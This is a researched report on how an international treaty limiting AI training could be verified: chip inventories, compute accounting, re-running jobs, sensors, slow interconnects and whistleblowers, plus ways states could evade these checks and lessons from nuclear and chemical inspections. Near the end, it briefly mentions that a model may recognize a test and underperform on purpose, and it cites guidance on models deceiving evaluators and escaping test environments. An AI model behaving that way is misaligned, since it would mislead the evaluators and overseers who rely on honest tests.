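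Even the mild rule is hard to check, because inspectors have to prove a negative. They can examine a run that a country has announced, but they also have to establish that none of its other chips carried out an unannounced one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the declared chips do the jobs that the country says they did?
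2. Did those jobs follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the country have chips that it has not declared?

A country that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds.

### Why count chips

A country cannot prove that it does not have a new training method, which may fit on a few pages. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Training data are also easy to copy and hide. Electricity use is harder to hide, but factories use electricity too, so it does not by itself indicate AI training.

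A large training run needs thousands of specialized AI chips, along with a building, a power supply and cooling, and the chips have few other uses on that scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. With so few producers, inspectors could count new chips at the factory.

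### How big the run would be

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A developer could reach that total with 29,000 chips in 100 days or 9,000 chips in about 320 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 29,000 would draw about 29 MW. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. In one test that they cite, software for detecting data centres in such images found every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones.

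Inspectors could therefore expect to find the building if nobody had disguised it, but they could not tell from the images what the chips inside were doing. Hundreds of other data centres were already above 10 MW in 2023. The slower version of the run, with 9,000 chips, would draw only 9 MW and might escape notice. Better hardware also makes a run less visible, since chips that did twice as much work per watt would cut the 29 MW draw to about 15 MW.

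### Declaring the chips and confirming the list

Each country would first list its AI chips, giving the serial number, owner and location of each. It would also keep records of what the chips did, including the code, data and saved versions of any model they trained. These records are much more sensitive than the list of chips because they contain the developers' most valuable secrets.

Inspectors would then visit listed sites, check a random sample of serial numbers against the list and install cameras to show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin this almost at once, because it requires political agreement but no new technology. Keeping the list complete should be fairly easy for new chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories.

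Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need only 0.14% of the world's stock. If the first list missed 1% of all chips, those chips could do about seven such runs at once.

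Chips could eventually report their locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. No one would need to visit the chip's owner. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect the key from a capable state, and estimate that more secure ones would take at least two years.

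### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can look for unexplained work through compute accounting, the same subtraction an auditor would use at a single developer. A site with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use 29% of them, so the operator can rule it out by proving how more than 71% were used.

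The same method is much less useful for a whole country. A country with a million chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and the secret run would need only 0.8% of them. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that its chips' output varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. Normal variation in a country's computing could therefore be larger than the violation. Inspectors would do better to account for each site separately and make it hard for sites to work together.

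They also have to convert operations into chip-days, which requires an assumption about efficiency. Suppose an operator declares a job of 5 × 10^25 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the job should take about 1.45 million chip-days. If the operator has secretly reached 5 × 10^14, the job takes only 1.16 million, which leaves 290,000 chip-days for something else. That is about an eighth of what a secret run of 10^26 operations would need at the faster speed.

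If inspectors assumed the faster speed for everyone, an honest operator whose chips reach only 3 × 10^14 would have about 770,000 chip-days that it could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. This would reduce false accusations but also give a rival better technology.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips use. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which makes the estimate harder to interpret. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares 10^25 operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations could come from this repetition or from an undeclared second job.

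### Checking the accounts

**Re-running part of a job.** A developer saves snapshots of a model as it trains. Inspectors can choose two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training between them and check whether they get nearly the same result. Suppose the snapshots divide a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspectors repeat ten. That takes about 29,000 chip-days, or a month on 1,000 chips. If 30% of the stretches are falsified, the inspectors have a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are falsified, the chance is about 10%. But a country that wanted to hide a large run inside a declared job would have to falsify much of that job.

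The country could still try to join pieces of several runs, or submit "training" code that only copies in weights prepared elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest making the country process its data in a random order it cannot choose, and testing whether each snapshot has memorized the data it was just trained on. The random order does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on such training.

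Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Inspectors could supply the chips and guard them inside a sealed room. The inspected country would guard the outside and let out only a short answer, such as "match" or "no match".

Power meters and other sensors placed beside the chips can show that chips were busy when the operator said they were idle, or that a declared job used more power than it should have. Inspectors could also read the code of a permitted job once, record its pattern of power use, and afterwards check only that the pattern stayed the same. A state might disguise training as ordinary use by making it, say, 20% slower, a delay it could easily accept. The recorded pattern makes this harder, but inspectors must read the code again whenever the job changes significantly.

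Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers. They reveal more than a power meter does, but at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to work out from such samples whether the chips did only the declared job. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspectors' equipment also needs the key.

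A more ambitious device is a secure processor sealed in a box with the AI chip. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install.

Inspectors could use security features inside the chips. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved software, which can then sign a certificate for every job. This gives the most direct view of what the chip did, but the inspected country physically holds the chip and may have designed it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's security technologies of this kind. Many flaws in a finished chip cannot be repaired, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

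**Slow connections.** Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, whereas a model can answer text questions on a few dozen to a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. One group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. This seems the best technical option for the near future. However, it could hamper permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow links would make it less effective.

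**Asking the staff.** OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. If 300 people knew about a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, there is a 95% chance that somebody would. With 30 people, the chance is 26%. In practice the chances are not independent, since a state can choose loyal employees and watch them all. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees visit the inspectors' office regularly, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

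The table gives the main assumption and drawback of each method. Most of the times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | Main assumption | Time needed | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip list, inspections and cameras | The country admits inspectors to every listed site | Under a year | Reveals where the chips are and how many there are |
| Re-running part of a job | Honest work gives matching results and faked work does not | 1 to 5 years | Severe if the sealed room leaks, since it holds code, data and weights |
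| Power meters and other sensors | Power use shows how much work a chip did | Meters exist, but the methods of interpreting them are unfinished | Low, unless inspectors also need to read code |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic are enough to identify the job | Unknown, since the analysis is unsolved | High, because the traffic contains parts of the model and its data |
| Security inside the chip | The owner cannot break the protection | At least 2 years for location reports, 3 to 5 for broader monitoring | Low in theory, but a flaw could expose everything |
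| Slow connections | Large training runs need fast links | Under a year | Very low |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Enough people know, and some will talk or lie badly | Available now | Moderate, since staff may reveal trade secrets |

Progress since 2024 has not closed the gaps. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten described the solutions for monitoring known chips as proposed but not finalized. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspections, slow connections and interviews. It would need to grant more access to make up for the missing technology.

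### Random checks

A breach may leave evidence on a chip, such as a broken seal, altered software or a gap in its log. If 1% of the chips on a country's list carry such evidence, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The arithmetic is the same as for the stop-order trials.

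A fast run would be easier to catch than a slow one. In a country with a million chips, a 100-day run would involve 2.9% of them, and inspectors would need about 100 checks to catch it. If the country spread the run over three years, it would need only about 2,600 chips at a time, and inspectors would need roughly 1,100 checks. A rule that requires notice before training begins gives inspectors more time to catch a slow run, but the traces have to last until inspectors arrive.

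These figures assume that every chip is equally likely to be checked and that inspectors never miss the evidence on a chip they check. If they notice a broken seal only half the time, they need 600 checks instead of 300. Detection can be much less likely if inspectors choose buildings instead of chips. If the run takes place in one of 200 data centres and the inspectors visit ten, they have a 5% chance of entering the right one, however many chips they examine at each.

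Inspectors should also expect false alarms. If accidents break the seals on one chip in 1,000, inspectors who check 300 chips in an honest country have a 26% chance of finding at least one broken seal. When they find one, they should examine that chip's records and the chips around it before anyone alleges a breach.

Checking the chips on the list, however many times, will not reveal a chip that is missing from it. Countries have to rely on satellite images, electricity records, informers and intelligence services to find unlisted chips.

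### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains "effective compute", the compute a developer uses multiplied by the improvement in efficiency. If a new method is ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations produces a model that would once have taken 10^26. The treaty's inspectors could do their work perfectly and still not be told about the more efficient method.

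Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of the lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and another group estimated threefold from the falling prices of open models. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

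The 60-fold figure is an average that depends on subjective weights. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, its author preferred the median, which a few unusual models affect less. The discussion also cites three capability levels without those models, where the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. The data leave out proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, which the author expected to make the estimate too low.

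The table shows how many chips would be needed, over 100 days, to match a model that now takes 10^26 operations.

| Yearly improvement | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 20 times | 29,000 | 1,400 | 72 | 4 |
| 60 times | 29,000 | 480 | 8 | Less than 1 |

The smallest numbers are hard to believe, and a rate measured over a few years may not continue. But even at the lowest rate, the run would draw less than 10 MW after a year and about 3 MW after two.

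Some research suggests that small developers benefit less from these improvements than the headline figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but the improvement could be only about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25.

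This gives some reassurance about hobbyists but little about a state that diverts a few thousand chips, because its training runs would still be very large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress more directly, by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its data covered too narrow a range of training runs to show how the gains depend on scale.

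Total training compute is also an unreliable guide to which model is better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have required notice of only the older model.

Countries could lower the threshold every year. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty on superintelligence already bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors both runs above 10^22 and groups of chips with the power of 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days. Inspectors would then have to visit many small laboratories that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

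A threshold in effective compute would track ability better, but inspectors would have to judge how good each developer's methods were, which counting chips was supposed to avoid. The draft treaty instead lets inspectors check that training code uses only approved techniques, and Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such a restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips and could stop useful research. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to permanently prevent a given ability from spreading, and would use verification to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

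### Splitting the run

A country could divide a large training run among 29 sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 1 MW, and none would look capable of the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid triggering a report. Banks can catch some customers who do this because the money passes through them. Cloud companies could similarly catch some customers who split runs across rented chips, but a developer that owns its chips doesn't go through an intermediary.

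Slow links between sites used to make it impractical to split a training run across them, but developers are getting better at training over such links. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored groups of chips, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or monitoring smaller groups. Monitoring smaller groups would catch more runs but require inspecting more sites. Counting chips from the factory onwards is more robust, because dividing 29,000 chips among more buildings does not change the total.

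A developer could also split the run over time by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, renaming the model and continuing to train it as a separate project. The treaty's limit should therefore apply to the combined training of a model and its ancestors, much as California's law counts later fine-tuning. Inspectors could enforce this by requiring a declared training history for any model that a country uses on a large scale.

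### Running models instead of training them

A limit on training does not restrict what a developer does with a finished model, and many current models do better when they have more time to reason. A developer could train a model just below the threshold, then spend more than 10^26 operations running it on a dangerous project, such as finding ways to train its successor.

Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because reinforcement learning involves so many attempts at tasks that much of it looks the same.

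The treaty could require notice of large training and inference jobs. Compute accounting can cover both because it measures how busy the chips were. Small jobs are harder to monitor. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a single cluster of only a few. If such a model were dangerous enough, inspectors would need to monitor almost every AI chip in the world. They also could not rely on a promise to delete the model, since nobody can prove that no copy remains. This is a strong argument for checking before training, while the project still needs thousands of chips.

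### Rules about behaviour

If the treaty also banned models that deceive their operators or help people build biological weapons, chip records could not show whether a model broke that rule. They could show that a training run used 8 × 10^25 operations and finished on March 3, but two runs with identical power use could produce a harmless model and a dangerous one.

Inspectors could still use the same equipment to confirm that the model in a sealed test was the one the declared run produced, and that the developer later deployed the same model. The result would be only as reliable as the test, and a model may recognize a test or underperform on purpose. The rule might also be inadequate, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

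### Could it work?

Sceptics can argue that a treaty is most likely to fail with the country that most wants to break it. That country could keep inspectors out of its military data centres, as Barnett expects some states to do, and outsiders could not tell whether those centres held AI chips. Much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and by the time engineers finish it, a dangerous training run may need only a tenth as many chips as it does now. A country that obeyed the treaty while its rival cheated might also fall behind in a technology with great military value.

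Optimists reply that inspectors do not need to catch everything. Scher and Thiergart aim to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-day run would then take more than 27 years. If countries can't agree on how to monitor a group of chips, they can also switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that no power reaches them. This fallback is crude and would be very costly, but it is reliable and requires no new technology.

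The optimists' other main argument is that several imperfect checks can be reliable in combination. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, a cheat would escape all of them only one time in eight. But power meters, network taps and security features all monitor only declared chips, so an undeclared site would evade all three. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known and newly made chips to remain workable as the threshold falls, but not the search for hidden ones.

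The optimists have the stronger case on a notice rule that covers the very largest training runs for a few years, if countries admit inspectors and begin counting chips soon. Their case is weaker than the sceptics' on a permanent ban on a particular ability, because the number of chips needed to develop that ability will keep falling. If efficiency triples each year, a rule that starts with a 29 MW data centre would have to cover sites of about 1 MW within three years.

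## Looking for hidden work and responding to a suspected treaty breach

Most ways of monitoring AI chips work only at sites that inspectors know about, so a government that meant to break a limit on training would have good reason to do it at a secret site. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, which hid much of its nuclear work while its declared sites passed inspection.

Checking a declaration is mostly bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, compares a country's records with what its inspectors weigh, count and film. But if a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing without exceeding the measurement error, and the agency counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Finding undeclared work is harder still, because inspectors don't know which site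 to visit and have to search a whole country for something that may not exist.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In 1969 Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, and none was missing. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working towards a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre.

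After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. An Iraqi defector described a programme to enrich uranium with giant magnets, and American satellites spotted suspicious equipment being moved. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the next month. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan and Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents. It then emerged that in 1990 Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb out of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency was checking.

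The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the countries that most worry their neighbours can decline it.

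Iraq also shows the danger of the opposite mistake, acting on a false suspicion of hidden work. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search later found no such programme.

### The Iranian record

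In Iran, exiles and foreign intelligence services found most of the hidden sites, and inspectors then confirmed what was there.

| Year | What came to light | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group announced it, and the IAEA visited in 2003 |
| 2003 | Particles of highly enriched uranium | IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces; much of the material had arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan |
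| 2009 | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow | American, British and French intelligence; Iran told the IAEA days before the three governments went public |
| 2019 | Uranium particles at a warehouse in Tehran | Israel had named the site in 2018, and IAEA inspectors took samples |
| 2025 | A third enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Iran declared it, but no inspector has seen it |

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, in which the agency says it still does not know where the plant is or what condition it is in. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell from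 the images whether the plant contains uranium.

Since the strikes, Iran has kept the IAEA out of virtually all its declared nuclear facilities except the Bushehr power station. The agency last estimated that Iran had more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran would have material for about ten after further enrichment. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its governing board that the lack of information is a "serious proliferation concern".

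The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Iran's mission to the agency replied that the board's resolutions were legally flawed and that the American and Israeli attacks had forced the inspectors out. Its statement, quoted in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, said normal inspections "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances". The attacks did interrupt the inspections, but more than a year later nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. Inspectors under an AI treaty who lost access for a year would have the same trouble locating chips, which are much easier to move.

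### Chemical and biological weapons

On paper, chemical inspectors have the strongest inspection rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The executive council of the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside, so it could have about five days to remove evidence.

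In the treaty's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and may face a retaliatory request. Inspectors might also find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and help a country that had used the five days to hide evidence. Members have generally preferred to ask questions in private. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

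Syria could have been the first country to face a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme. No member had demanded a challenge inspection of any of them.

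The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, partly under the cover of a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from two of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and put companies' secrets at risk.

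### Which of these AI resembles

| | What inspectors can look for | Civilian use | How easily a cheat can copy the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Large plants and material that leaves traces | Mostly power and medicine | Every bomb needs more uranium or plutonium |
| Chemical | Factories, stocks and ingredients | A vast private industry | Every weapon needs more chemicals |
| Biological | Often only an ordinary laboratory | Medicine and farming | A small sample can grow into a large one |
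| AI | Thousands of chips and a large power supply during training | Almost every industry | Anyone with the weights can make a perfect copy |

A large training run resembles a nuclear programme because both need scarce equipment in a large building. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to dual use, because its inspectors routinely visit private factories that have legitimate customers and trade secrets. Once training ends, the closest comparison is the Biological Weapons Convention, because a copy of a model is easy to hide. A country that destroys a uranium plant under supervision can be much weaker afterwards, but one that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept another copy.

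A country may also be able to imitate a rival's model without stealing the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation "groundless". If imitation saves enough computation, a country might stay below a treaty's limit and still get much of the ability the limit was meant to control.

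An analysis in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, summarized in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, warns against modelling AI governance on that of nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb under their own strict control, whereas private companies are building AI. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to make the danger undeniable. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will agree to intrusive inspections soon. They are weaker reasons to doubt the inspectors' techniques, since private ownership doesn't make a data centre physically harder to inspect.

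### Clues to a hidden data centre

Satellite images alone are weak evidence, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger sources. Electricity records could show that a supposed warehouse uses 30 megawatts, though a government that owns the power company could falsify the records or supply the building with its own generators.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Suppose a country has received a million AI chips. Inspectors find 950,000 of them and see proof that 20,000 were scrapped. The missing 30,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Theft or clerical errors could also explain the gap, so it does not prove that such a run exists. It also does not show where the chips are.

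Supply records are already unreliable for chips under American export controls. The US government is investigating possible smuggling by an executive tied to Megaspeed International, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Records from foreign suppliers will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. A government could rent chips in another country, so inspectors would also need the customer records of foreign cloud companies.

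Intelligence services can intercept messages or recruit someone inside the project. But Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find such evidence hard to verify. The forged Niger documents show why they should still try. Defectors can explain what a building is for, which satellite images can't show, but they also have reasons to exaggerate, especially if they want asylum.

Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that one in 100 large unidentified buildings contains a hidden AI data centre. If satellite pictures of one building show a pattern of cooling equipment that is ten times as common at AI data centres as at other buildings, the chance that it contains one rises from 1% to about 9%. If a missing shipment of chips was last seen nearby, and this is five times as likely when the building contains an AI data centre, the chance rises to 34%. An engineer's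 testimony that is ten times as likely if the building contains one raises it to 83%. But if the engineer had only heard about the satellite pictures, the testimony would add almost nothing.

### Looking without taking secrets

Even at 83%, inspectors have to enter the building. The country will object that it contains military or commercial secrets, and may be right. Inspectors usually respond by offering "managed access". Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

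Suppose the country says the suspicious building is a military weather centre. Inspectors need to know whether it contains undeclared AI chips, how many there are and whether fast cables connect them. They do not need to read any forecasts, so staff could switch off the screens and cover the labels on other equipment. If the building has 400 racks and AI chips fill one in ten, inspectors who open 20 racks at random have a nearly 90% chance of finding some of the chips.

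The treaty should therefore make possessing an undeclared group of chips a breach in itself. Inspectors could then establish the breach by counting hardware, without seeing any code or weights. If only the training were a breach, they would have to prove what the chips had been doing. That would require much more intrusive inspections, and training is much easier to hide than chips. Uranium particles can survive years of cleaning, as the Tehran warehouse showed, but an operator can wipe a server in hours and leave no comparable trace in the building.

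### From suspicion to penalty

North Korea's case went through every stage of the nuclear procedure. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for an explanation and found the answers unconvincing. In February 1993 it demanded access to two suspected waste sites through a special inspection, which covers places outside the routine ones. It also took the unusual step of showing its board American satellite images of the sites.

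North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found it in breach in April and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed a penalty, abstained even on this resolution. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but later collapsed. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb and 13 years after the referral.

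The inspectors had done their job well. They found the discrepancy within months of their first visits, and the procedure failed at the stages that diplomats controlled. The same could happen to an AI treaty at several points:

- A government with good intelligence might keep it secret to protect its source, so the treaty body would have nothing to ask about.
- Members of the governing board might vote with their allies. They might also demand certainty, which the accused country can prevent by keeping inspectors out.
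- A permanent member of the Security Council can protect a friend. In 2017 a Russian veto ended the joint UN and OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria.
- Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. When Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

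Treaty drafters can remove some of these obstacles. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear practice, a country that refuses to cooperate may be presumed to be hiding a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal a violation too. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by letting any party trigger the return of UN sanctions. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the result.

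The United States and China are the two countries most able to break an AI treaty, and both have a veto in the Security Council, so referring either one to it would be almost useless. The more realistic penalty is that the other side stops observing the limit. That would hurt the violator enough to deter some cheating, but it would also end the treaty. Smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary shutdown of some chips, would give the injured side something to demand first.

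### Catching a breach in time

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of bomb-grade material within about a month, because a country could turn it into bomb parts in a few weeks. An AI treaty needs a similar deadline. The table applies a procedure that many diplomats would consider fast to an illustrative 100-day secret run.

| Day | What happens | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Analysts notice the building | 20% trained |
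| 30 | The treaty body asks for an explanation within 30 days | 30% trained |
| 60 | The country says it is a weather centre, and the body demands an inspection | 60% trained |
| 84 | Inspectors enter after 24 days of argument, the longest that the 2015 Iran deal allowed | 84% trained |
| 100 | Inspectors are still writing their report | Finished |
| 130 | The governing board meets and finds a breach | In use for a month, with copies elsewhere |

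The country in this example got its model even though every official met the deadline. If it had three days to explain and five more to admit the inspectors, they would be inside by day 38. The treaty could also require the country to switch off the building when the request arrives on day 30, with inspectors or a remote power meter to confirm the shutdown. An innocent weather centre would then lose about eight days of work, and the treaty body could compensate it. A country is unlikely to accept a shutdown of a building that runs its air defences, so the treaty would need exceptions, which a cheating country would try to use.

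A quick penalty matters less if the country gains little from the finished model before others catch up. It matters most if the model can speed up research on its successor, since even a few months' lead might then grow. More efficient training could also shorten the training run, so a procedure that is fast enough in a treaty's first year may be too slow by the third.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

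No government has agreed to let foreign inspectors check its AI training. In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

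Such a channel could keep a rogue agent's attack from being mistaken for an act of war, but it carries only what each government chooses to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the channel. The second question is hard to answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for either evaluating models or discussing risk with China. China has a similar problem.

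Trump ruled out much more openness for now because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who thinks inspectors would mainly help the other side catch up has little reason to admit them.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would be very hard to verify, since an outsider would have to know who gave an order and whether that person had really decided anything. The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI. Neither meeting's announced results included inspections of data centres, chips or models.

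China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China has also published guidance on AI risks, which include models deceiving their evaluators and escaping test environments. But the inspection powers apply only to services offered to the public, so they would not cover a secret government model, and they give foreigners no access.

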